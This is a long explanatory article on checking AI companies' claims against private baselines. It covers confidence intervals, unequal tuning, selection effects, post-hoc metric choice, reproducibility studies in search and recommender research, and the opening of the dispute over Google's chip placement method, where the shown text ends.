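# Checking AI companies' performance claims when the baseline and the data are private

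## What a claim against a private baseline says, and how it can mislead

Companies that build AI systems usually announce a new one by comparing it with an old one, saying, for example, that it makes fewer mistakes or blocks more spam. Often only the company can run the old system or see the data on which it tested the two. Anyone who doubts the claim then has to rely on the company's statement, because they can't repeat the test. They could repeat it with a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can download, with an agreed way of scoring.

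An invented but typical claim is "40% fewer errors than our previous model on internal traffic". The previous model is the *baseline*, the system or method the company compares the new one with. It is a *private baseline* because outsiders cannot run or inspect it. Internal traffic, the requests that real users send to the company's product, is *proprietary data*, which the company holds and does not release. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish some of their safety figures in the same form.

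To check the sentence, a reader would need:

- the old system, or at least its exact version, and whether users actually had that version;
- the *tuning* that each system received, meaning how far engineers had adjusted its settings to get its best performance on this task;
- the data: which requests, from which users and which weeks, and how the company picked them;
- the metric, which is the rule that turns outputs into a number, and here above all what counts as an error;
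- the sample size;
- the number of attempts, meaning how many candidate versions and test runs came before the one in the announcement;
- who ran the test, and what they stood to gain from the result.

The invented sentence includes almost none of this, and no settled convention requires a company to add it. The US standards agency NIST wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

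Engineers normally tune a system on one set of data and measure it on a separate *test set*. If they use the same prompts for both, the settings come to fit those particular prompts, and the score overstates how well the system will do on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best out of a model for a test. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a rule of thumb that evaluators tune on 70 to 80% of the questions and keep the rest for the final measurement.

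The "40%" is a relative improvement. If errors fall from 5% of requests to 3%, the absolute improvement is 2 percentage points and the relative improvement is 2 divided by 5, or 40%. The same change raises accuracy from 95% to 97%, a relative increase of about 2%. All of these figures are correct, and a press office will tend to pick the largest. Drops from 50% to 30% and from 0.05% to 0.03% are also "40% fewer errors", but a user would notice only the first.

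### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have decent reasons to keep some of this material private. Internal traffic consists of what people typed, including medical questions and unreleased source code. Deleting the names does not reliably make such text anonymous. A production system that engineers have improved for years is also a trade secret, and publishing it so that outsiders can check one comparison would reveal it to competitors. Publishing tests for dangerous capabilities can also spread dangerous information, since a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon contains questions about building weapons and sometimes good answers.

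California law accepts several of these reasons. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires frontier developers to publish certain safety documents but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

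Secrecy can also make a test better. If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*, the model may score well by recalling them. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which catalogues failures from 107 critical surveys of machine learning research, reports that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition test, had duplicates in the training set. Performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms once researchers removed the duplicates. The International Network notes that private questions reduce this risk. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

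These reasons justify withholding the prompts and the old system, but they hardly apply to the rest of the list. A company could publish the number of prompts, the number of candidate versions, the effort spent tuning each system and its definition of an error without exposing any user data or test questions. Competitors might infer the size of the research effort from the number of attempts, and a raw error rate can be embarrassing, but these are much weaker reasons for secrecy than protecting a patient's medical history. Readers also need these details to judge whether a gain is real. Each of the four mechanisms below can produce a reported gain with little or no actual progress, even if nobody lies.

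### Too few prompts

Suppose the company put 500 prompts to each system. The old one made 25 errors (5%) and the new one 15 (3%), so the whole "40% reduction" consists of ten prompts. Another 500 prompts from the same traffic would have given somewhat different counts, and the usual way to express that uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval: a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, it would contain the true difference 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language models. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

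$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

and the interval is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

Here the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/500 + 0.03 \times 0.97/500}$, or about 1.24 percentage points. The interval is 2 ± 2.4 points, or about −0.4 to +4.4. The data are consistent with a new system that is slightly worse than the old one or one that has eliminated nearly all the errors. Two points remains the best single guess. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't settle whether the new system is better, and they don't show that the two systems are equal.

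The relative figure leaves out the starting error rate, which greatly affects what the figure means. The three rows below all show "40% fewer errors" with 500 prompts per system, but they start from different error rates.

| Old and new error rate | Errors counted | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 250 and 150 | 20 points | 14.1 to 25.9 points |
| 5% and 3% | 25 and 15 | 2 points | −0.4 to 4.4 points |
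| 1% and 0.6% | 5 and 3 | 0.4 points | −0.7 to 1.5 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 5% to 3%, the company would need around 1,500 prompts per system. If it had only 500 and followed the advice to set most of them aside for tuning, it might have 100 left for the final measurement, and the headline claim would be based on 5 errors against 3. With counts that low, the formula is only a rough guide.

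The interval can shrink if both systems answered the same 500 prompts, because a prompt that is hard for both no longer adds noise to the difference. Suppose 12 of the new system's 15 errors were on prompts that the old system also got wrong. The systems then differ on only 16 prompts, with the new one right on 13 and the old one right on 3. The interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero. If the two systems failed on entirely different prompts, the interval is about −0.5 to 4.5 points. The announcement would be the same in both cases. Miller therefore recommends that reports give the question-by-question differences, with their standard error, whenever two models are given the same test.

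Real traffic, however, tends to widen the uncertainty, because one user may send thirty similar requests, which carry less information than thirty unrelated ones. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found that the correct standard error was 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. An interval three times as wide around the 2-point gain would run from roughly −5 to +9. Language models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so a result based on a single run per prompt depends a good deal on chance, which averaging over more runs would reduce. Understated standard errors seem to be common. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition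 Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Even a company with millions of users can have too small a sample to measure how often its AI's answers are wrong. Sample size is mostly not a problem for anything a computer can count, such as clicks or crashes. But someone has to decide whether an answer was wrong, and when that takes a paid expert, 500 prompts is already a substantial job. Rare failures are harder still to measure, since even a big sample may contain only a handful of them.

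### Unequal tuning

Now suppose that sampling noise is negligible. The old system scores 80 on some 100-point test as engineers find it, with settings that nobody has touched for a year. Some work on those settings would have raised it to 84. The new system has had months of such work and scores 85. The announcement reports a gain of 5 points:

$$85 - 80 = (85 - 84) + (84 - 80) = 1 + 4.$$

The new system's gain over the old one falls from 5 points to 1 when both are tuned equally, because the same tuning would have raised the old system's score by 4 points.

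Whether "5" is misleading depends on what the company is claiming. A customer who switches from the old system to the new one does get 5 points more, so for that customer the old system as found is the right comparison. If the company claims that its new architecture or training method is better, or if a reader takes the figure as a measure of how fast AI is progressing, the right figure is 1. Companies seldom specify in their announcements which claim they are making. The new system's running cost also matters, because a customer might prefer the old one at 84 to a much more expensive one at 85.

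The imbalance can be unintentional. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), Jessica Hullman observed that researchers have every reason to keep adjusting their own model and much less reason to improve the one it has to beat. Unequal tuning budgets recur in the catalogue by Liao and colleagues, in published research where outsiders could at least re-run the baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens a baseline to the control in an experiment, which must get similar care for the comparison to mean anything.

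A baseline can lose ground in several ways besides neglected settings:

- The company compares the new system with a weak predecessor and leaves out a stronger one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that developers usually get to choose the competitors.
- The developer re-scores the old system in the same session as the new one and obtains a lower figure than earlier reports gave, a risk that the same paper describes.
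- The old system receives prompts that engineers wrote for the new one. A model that does badly with an unsuitable prompt may do well with another, so identical prompts are not automatically fair.
- The new system gets more computing time per answer. Many current models have an adjustable level of "reasoning effort", and more effort generally brings better scores at a higher cost.
- The developer never tries a simple method, such as an elementary statistical model, which might have done just as well.

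If the baseline is public, a sceptic can correct any of these problems by rerunning the old system with better settings. Outsiders can't do this with a private baseline, and they can't even tell which way the bias runs. For example, if the old production system has been tuned for ten years and its replacement is only half-finished, the announced gain understates what the new method could do. The textbook's remedy is to state the tuning budget. In its example, the researchers gave every method 30 tuning runs, then fixed the settings and tested them on five held-out cases. A company could report the same details in two sentences without revealing its system.

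### Picking the winner

A developer usually builds many new versions, tests them and releases the one with the best score. There is nothing wrong with that, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calls such selection unavoidable. But it is misleading for the company to report the winning score as though it had tested only one version. Each measured score is true quality plus noise, so the top version is likely to be one whose noise was favourable, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

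In the simplest case all the versions are equally good. Choosing the best score then amounts to choosing the luckiest measurement. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by $\sigma m_N$ on average, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx.$$

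In this formula $\varphi(x)$ is the density of one draw at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the others fall below it. For two versions with equal noise, *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives the exact solution $m_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56. For ten versions $m_N$ is 1.54, and for 27 it is 2.00. Twenty-seven is a realistic number, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, shortly before it released Llama 4.

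This alone could produce the "40% fewer errors" in the invented announcement. Suppose the old system and all 27 new candidates have the same true error rate of 5%, so there has been no progress. Each candidate is tested on its own random sample of 500 prompts, so its measured error rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/500}$, or about 1 percentage point. The luckiest of the 27 will therefore have a measured error rate about 2 points too low, at about 3%, which is 40% below the old system's true rate.

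The calculation assumes that the candidates are equally good, that their noise is independent, roughly normal and of the same size, and that the company reports the measurement it used to choose. When these assumptions don't hold, the reported score is usually less inflated than the calculation suggests. If every candidate answers the same 500 prompts, an easy set raises all their scores together, so chance differences between candidates are smaller. If the candidates truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *Decision System Engineering* uses the term reliability for the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. With normal distributions and a reliability of one half, the winner keeps about half of its lead over the average candidate in a new test. Using more prompts also reduces the bias, but halving it takes four times as many.

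Repeating the whole exercise does not expose the problem. *The random analyst* (2026) shows that the best score in a large search varies less from one search to the next than a single score does, about half as much for 27 candidates. A team that built 27 new candidates next quarter, again with no real improvement, would again find a winner with an error rate of about 3% and might take the agreement as confirmation. The remedy is to retest the chosen version on prompts that were not used to choose it, where its error rate would return to about 5%.

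Some evidence suggests that selection does less harm than this arithmetic implies. Researchers spent a decade choosing models by their scores on the same well-known public test sets. Liao and colleagues report that the studies which looked for harm from this reuse found little or none, in image recognition and in more than 100 public prediction contests. Selection distorts results most when the test is small and the candidates are close together. Whether a company's internal test fits that description depends on the sample size and the number of attempts, which only the company can count.

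### Choosing the measure afterwards

A developer can also keep the same system and test but choose the scoring method that gives the most favorable result. Suppose the 25 and 15 errors in the earlier example were wrong answers, and that the old system also declined 10 requests it should have answered, while the new one declined 25. Wrong answers fell by 40%, but total failures of both kinds rose from 35 to 40, or 14%. Both figures come from the same 1,000 outputs, and either could be the right one to report, depending on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Readers should be worried if the company chose its definition of "error" after seeing both figures.

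Small technical choices can affect a score as much as the choice of model. In machine translation, the standard score, BLEU, depends on settings that papers often leave out. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that changing all of these settings together moves the score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems for one dataset were 0.14 points apart. Hullman describes a paper on predicting civil wars whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. The researchers smoothed the curve they used to compute performance, and that choice alone made as much difference as the gap between the best and worst models.

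The choice of data can mislead in the same way. A company can break internal traffic down by language, country, product, type of customer or week. If it looks at 20 independent slices and the two systems are equal on all of them, the chance that at least one slice shows a statistically significant gain for the new system is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, about 40%. The company can then announce the gain on that slice, perhaps describing it as "traffic from business customers", without mentioning the other 19. Dropping awkward prompts has a similar effect, and an engineer can nearly always find a sensible reason to drop a few.

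Other sciences deal with this through *preregistration*, in which researchers write down what they will measure and how before they collect any data. The International Network regards this as best practice for AI evaluations too. The Network accepts that evaluators sometimes have to revise a scoring rule after seeing a model's output, and asks them to record each revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record is useful within a company even if it is never published, but it helps outsiders only if someone they trust can confirm that the plan came before the results.

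### Three separate questions

Doubts about a private comparison tend to run together, and they are easier to handle apart.

If the company measured the number, there should be logs showing 25 errors and 15 errors. The direct check is *reproduction*, which means obtaining the reported result again with the authors' own code and data. Reproduction can fail even when everyone is honest. In a 2018 exercise that Hullman recounts, volunteers tried to reproduce 95 machine learning papers from the material the authors supplied, and only 32.7% of the reported attempts reproduced most of the work.

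Reproducing a result cannot show whether the comparison was fair, because an exact re-run repeats any unfairness. The neglected baseline will score 80 again and the new system 85. To judge fairness, a reader needs to know how each side was tuned, which candidates lost, and which definitions the company tried and dropped. Liao and colleagues call this fairness internal validity, meaning whether a result is sound on its own test, and all four mechanisms above are failures of it.

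External validity is whether a result holds elsewhere, and establishing it takes new evidence even when the original test was perfectly fair. *Replication* tests a reported result with a new implementation, new data or both. *External validation* tests a finished system on data from a place or period that its developer did not use. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Even that wider population contains only questions that resemble the test. If the test drew on internal traffic that came mostly from American programmers, the population would not cover a hospital whose staff write in Portuguese about drug doses. The hospital would have to try both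 systems on its own requests.

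## Re-running published methods against well-tuned baselines

Unlike most company announcements, academic research often uses public test data and compares new methods with older ones that are also public. Several groups have used these to re-examine whole batches of papers. Much of this work concerns search engines and recommender systems (programs that choose which films or products to show a user). Both are also commercial products, so these studies are a natural place to check how often claimed gains hold up.

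### A decade of search results

Search researchers have long had shared tests from TREC, a US programme that supplies collections of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Anyone can compare two published scores on the same collection, even if neither author did. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) made such comparisons on a large scale, using scores reported at two conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008.

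Dozens of the experiments claimed an improvement, but a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, found no overall gain in absolute effectiveness on the standard collections after ten years of such claims.

Real gains ought to compound. If ten papers in a row each raise the best score by 2%, the total gain is

$$1.02^{10} - 1 \approx 0.22,$$

or about 22%. A best score of 0.300 would become 0.366. If the best score is still 0.300, the field can't have had ten such gains in a row. A reader can apply this check with nothing more than a shared test and the published scores, and without knowing which papers are at fault.

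The check doesn't prove that any single paper misreported its numbers. Suppose the best system scores 0.300, and ten teams each improve a neglected system from 0.280 to 0.286. All ten can accurately report a 2% gain, but the best score is still 0.300. Gains can also overlap when two techniques improve results for the same queries. Lin (2018) reports in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that Armstrong and colleagues put much of the blame on weak baselines and showed that techniques that help a weak system often do less for a strong one. Lin also cites later work in which such a technique made a strong system worse.

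### Neural search methods

Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, suspected that the same thing was happening again with neural networks. He took two papers from the previous two months, withheld their titles, and compared their scores with those of two much older methods, BM25 and RM3. BM25 ranks documents by how often the query's words occur in them, giving rare words more weight. RM3 runs the query once, picks out typical words from the top documents, adds them to the query and searches again. Lin tuned both by trying every setting in a grid, 760 for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3.

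Both papers used Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with 250 queries. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. The two papers split the queries differently, so scores are not comparable across columns.

| Method | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best traditional baseline in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
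| Best neural method in the paper | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| BM25 with RM3, after Lin's tuning | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

The first paper's 3.7% gain disappears against the tuned method, although the neural system keeps a small lead in the share of relevant documents among the top 20. The second paper's method, reported as 9% better than its baseline, is 9% worse than the tuned one. The paper described its baselines as "very strong", but Lin got a better score from plain BM25 just by adjusting its settings. Neither neural method came close to the best system submitted to TREC in 2004, which scored 0.3331.

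Lin chose these papers as examples, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. The second paper was also mainly about a different collection. Without the original outputs, Lin couldn't test whether the remaining differences were statistically significant. Lin doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. Lin's explanation is that tuning a baseline takes effort and can only make a researcher's own contribution look smaller.

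A year after writing the essay, Lin published a recantation, *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which reports a great deal of progress in the intervening months. A weak comparison leaves a paper's claim unproven, but the approach may still turn out to work.

### Neural recommenders

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) measured a failure rate, extending work that three of them had published in 2019. They searched six conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers proposing a neural method of listing the items a user is most likely to want, based on the behaviour of many users, and found 26 such papers.

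To be included in the re-run, a paper needed working source code from its authors and at least one public dataset. If code was missing or broken, the team emailed the authors and waited 30 days. Twelve of the 26 papers met both requirements, including only one of the seven from RecSys, the field's own conference.

The team ran the 12 methods on the original data with the original metrics, and used up to 13 older methods as baselines. They tried 50 settings for each baseline. The first 15 were random, and a search procedure chose the rest based on earlier results. For all but one of the neural methods, the team used the settings that their authors had reported as best.

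Very simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, beat eight of the 12 neural methods. When the team added linear models and other non-neural machine learning to the comparison, only one neural method was still clearly better, and only on one of its datasets.

This may be a little harsh on the neural methods. Each had to beat the best of a dozen or so baselines, and the best of a dozen scores is partly due to luck, as it is when a company picks the top candidate from many. But claiming to advance the state of the art means claiming to beat all of them. The authors may also have acted in good faith. Two of the simple methods, which follow random paths through the links between users and items, did well but were almost unknown, so few researchers would have thought to include them.

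Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite a similar result by Steffen Rendle and colleagues on a related task, predicting the rating a user will give an item. Many algorithms published between 2015 and 2019 failed to beat older ones once Rendle's team tuned the older ones properly.

A baseline can also be weak because somebody programmed it wrongly. GRU4Rec is a neural recommender from 2015 that other researchers often use as a baseline. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) compared its official code with six versions written by other people. One of the six, in a popular collection from Microsoft, was a different algorithm under the same name. None of the other five had all the features of the original, and most had bugs. One type of bug reversed a setting, so the share of the network that was meant to be switched off during training was the share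 kept on. Hidasi helped invent GRU4Rec and has an interest in its reputation, but the code is public and anyone can check the findings. Outsiders who rebuild a company's system, as some did with Google's chip placement method, run the same risk of programming it wrongly.

### Faults that survive a re-run

Better baselines don't help if the test itself is faulty. *Data leakage* is a broader problem than contamination: the model gets information from the test data during training, or relies on information that it would not have in real use. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a project by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists 41 papers, covering 30 fields, whose authors found such errors in a total of 648 papers. The list leaves out searches that found no errors, so it gives no overall rate, but in law, for example, reviewers found errors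 in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had compared complex machine learning models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and reported that the complex models were better. All four had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of them.

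Someone had to go through the code and check where the data came from to find these errors. They could not be found by reading the papers, and running the published code unchanged would have repeated them. A company whose internal test has a leak might report the same false gain quarter after quarter.

### What shared code and data make possible

More than half of the recommender papers couldn't be compared with the baselines because outsiders couldn't run their methods. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) studied how much reproducibility depends on what authors share. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight of the 30 because they couldn't get the data or hardware needed, then spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

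They fully reproduced six papers and partly reproduced five. The success rate was 86% (6 of 7) when the original authors had shared both code and data, and 33% (5 of 15) when they had shared only data. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 42 to 100% and 12 to 62%. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Badly documented code worked about as well as good code, but badly documented data usually led to failure.

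A failure in this study doesn't mean the paper was wrong. The team often ran out of its 40 hours before finishing, and it chose not to ask authors for help. In an earlier project, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues report that he succeeded with 63.5%, and with 84% after contacting the authors.

A company's claim about a private baseline is like the eight papers the team set aside. It could not be tested, so it would count as neither a success nor a failure.

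### Checks in 2026

Researchers now have regular places to publish this kind of work. RecSys opened a reproducibility track in 2020, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveys its 51 papers up to 2025. The track grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025, partly because the organisers also began to accept datasets, software and surveys. The papers use the same few datasets as the research they check, so a method that works only on those datasets could pass several rounds of checking. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, also made reproducibility an official track this year, with 16 accepted papers, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

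Claims of victory often still rest on thin evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took up to 20 top models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. For each pair, Oh asked whether the model with the better average:

- won on more than 60% of the individual tasks;
- had an average lead of more than 0.2 standard deviations, measured by how much the lead varied from task to task;
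- stayed ahead after the removal of its most favourable tasks, up to a fifth of the total.

In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these tests. On MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models. A model that fails can still be better on average, but its lead may come from a handful of tasks that a particular customer never uses. Readers can't check this when a company publishes only an overall percentage.

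AI judges add a further source of error. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and a company can do the same with its internal traffic. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such grades to find out how small a difference the judges can detect. With $Q$ questions, $J$ judges and $R$ repeated gradings, the error variance $V$ of a system's average score is

$$V = \frac{A}{Q} + \frac{B}{J} + \frac{1}{QJ}\left(C + \frac{D}{R}\right).$$

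The first term arises because some systems happen to suit some questions, and the second because some judges favour some systems. In the third, $C$ covers combinations of the two and $D$ is leftover randomness. Anand estimated $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ from the grades. The smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is about $1.96\sqrt{2V}$. Adding questions shrinks every term except the second, so if a company grades a million answers with one judge, that judge's preference for one system over another remains in full.

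On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four question sets at their usual sizes. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28, below that range. Those limits came from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, so a modern panel should detect smaller differences. Judges were far more consistent when they chose between two answers than when they graded each one separately. But in those comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to show every pair in both orders.

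AI agents have made it much cheaper to attempt a reproduction. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result to reproduce from each. For papers released with code, data and the trained model, the best agent reproduced the result 41% of the time. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model and 15% when it had to write the code. An average run cost about $12.

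These rates reflect the agents' ability at least as much as the papers' reproducibility. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents gave up early. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and stronger agents would probably have done better. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. The team had no human reproduction for comparison, so it could not separate agent error from chance differences between runs and machines, or from errors in the papers.

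In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv made a much larger attempt to check the major claims of every paper at ICML, another leading conference (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*). Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%, and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. The verdicts were not always reliable. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers overturned some supposed falsifications. Many other cases remained unresolved because materials were missing or participants had run only a small version of the experiment.

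SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, looked at the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks from almost 24,000 submissions. It completed re-runs of 105 papers and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper, roughly 700 times the price of a RECLAIM run, which aimed at one result in its cheapest form.

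One reason for the low rates is that authors often release only part of what they used. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an AI tool to trace published results back to the code behind them. Of 100 papers, 87 came with code, but the tool found the code for every result it traced in only eight papers.

### From academic methods to company systems

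All of these studies concern published research, and none counted how often a company's gain over a private baseline disappears when the baseline is tuned better. Applying their findings to companies' claims is therefore an inference.

Unlike a researcher testing a rival's method, a company has a good reason to tune the old system, because the company is still using it. If better settings would increase sales or prevent complaints, the company loses money every day it leaves them unchanged. It can also test the real old system, which avoids the errors that crept into the copies of GRU4Rec. It may lose customers if it replaces a good product with a worse one, and it can run an A/B test before switching. The academic failures may also have had a cause that doesn't apply to companies. Lin accepted that search companies might get impressive gains from neural networks by training them on vast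 records of user behaviour, which academics didn't have.

But engineers tune a production system for purposes that include speed and running cost, and they may have given up some accuracy for faster answers. If the new system can take twice as long, a fair baseline would be the old system given the same time, and the company has no commercial reason to build that. It may also stop tuning the old system once the engineers move to the replacement. Customers and A/B tests protect the company against launching something worse, but they don't prevent it from overstating a small gain. In the earlier example, the new system was still the better product, even though equal tuning would have cut its gain from 5 points to 1.

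Companies also choose which comparisons to announce. Imagine 100 attempts to improve a product, of which 50 work. If teams announce 45 of the successes and 30 of the failures as improvements, 60% of the announcements are true. If an internal review stops all but five of the failures, 90% are true. An announcement is therefore about as reliable as the review behind it, which outsiders rarely see. In academic search research, according to Lin, a win was nearly a requirement for publication at a top conference. Researchers who proposed neural recommenders likewise routinely claimed substantial progress, so their claims didn't help readers find the one method in 12 that clearly beat the older ones.

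The academic failures came to light because the data were public and other people could run the methods. Lin pointed out that academics cannot repeat results that depend on a search company's records of user behaviour, and called such models "unscientific". A competitor with similar records might be able to repeat them, but would be unlikely to publish the results. The small number of exposed failures in industry is therefore weak evidence that failures there are rare.

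The academic record suggests that competent people often report gains over baselines they have neglected, without any intent to deceive. It does not show that eleven in 12 company claims are unfounded, because that figure comes from one kind of recommender over four years, in a field where researchers already had grounds for suspicion. Neglected baselines are becoming easier to avoid, since a company could give its old system to the same kind of agents that now reproduce papers, with the same tuning budget as the new system received.

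The compounding check also works on companies' claims. Suppose a company announces "40% fewer errors" for five versions in a row. The error rate should have fallen to $0.6^5$ of its starting value, or about 8%. A product that began with errors on 5% of requests should now make them on about 0.4%. If customers still find errors on 3%, the five gains cannot all have carried over to their requests. This holds only if the kind of traffic and the definition of an error stayed the same throughout, and an outsider usually has to ask the company whether they did.

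## Rebuilding a company's system from outside: Google's chip placement method

When a company publishes a description of its system but only part of the code, outsiders can try to rebuild the rest and run their own tests. The best-documented attempt concerns a Google method for laying out computer chips, now called AlphaChip. Google reported in 2021 that the method matched or beat human engineers on chip designs that only Google could see. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the missing parts and have tested the method twice. The wider dispute over Google's claims has included a lawsuit, a retraction and investigations at two journals.

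### How the method places a chip

Engineers divide a chip into blocks. A block can contain a few hundred large components called macros, which are mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Poor placement lengthens the wires, which slows signals and wastes power, or forces too many wires through one area. Once the macros are placed, commercial software places the standard cells and routes the wires.

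That software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, and a learning system needs tens of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, therefore trained theirs on a quick substitute, the *proxy cost*:

$$\text{cost} = W + \lambda C + \gamma D.$$

$W$ estimates wirelength, counting each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains all its points. $C$ is congestion, the share of wiring space that would be in use in the most crowded parts of the block. $D$ is density, or how full the fullest areas are. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much congestion and density count. A lower cost is better.

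The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a score. One attempt at a layout goes as follows:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first, each at the centre of a grid square.
3. A simple simulation then places the clusters. Connections act as springs that pull components together, and overlapping components push each other apart.
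4. The program calculates the proxy cost, and training adjusts the network to make low-cost layouts more likely.

Engineers can train the network on other blocks before training it on the one it has to place, a step called pre-training. Google pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, then trained for up to six more hours on each new block.

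### The 2021 claim

The paper, published in *Nature*, reported that the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics" in under six hours instead of months. The evidence came from five TPU blocks whose details Google kept confidential. The main comparison was with the layouts Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those from RePlAce, an academic placement program.

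The published figures are mixed. Google's method produced shorter wires than the engineers did on three of the five blocks, and its wires were about 2% shorter on average. Its worst timing violation (how late the slowest signal arrives) was smaller on all five blocks, but its total violations were larger on three. RePlAce had the shortest wires on three blocks, but by Google's criteria three of its five layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late or too many wires crowded together.

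The dispute came to centre on another comparison, with simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that improve the layout's score. Early on it also keeps some changes that worsen the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. Mirhoseini and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings and random starts, and the best annealing layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than their own method's. These were only proxy figures, and the paper gave no final chip measurements for annealing.

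Google's researchers counted one GPU as ten ordinary processors and calculated that annealing had used 2,880 processor-hours and their method 1,920. The 1,920 figure excludes pre-training, which took another 19,200 processor-hours by the same count, although a company can spread that time over many blocks.

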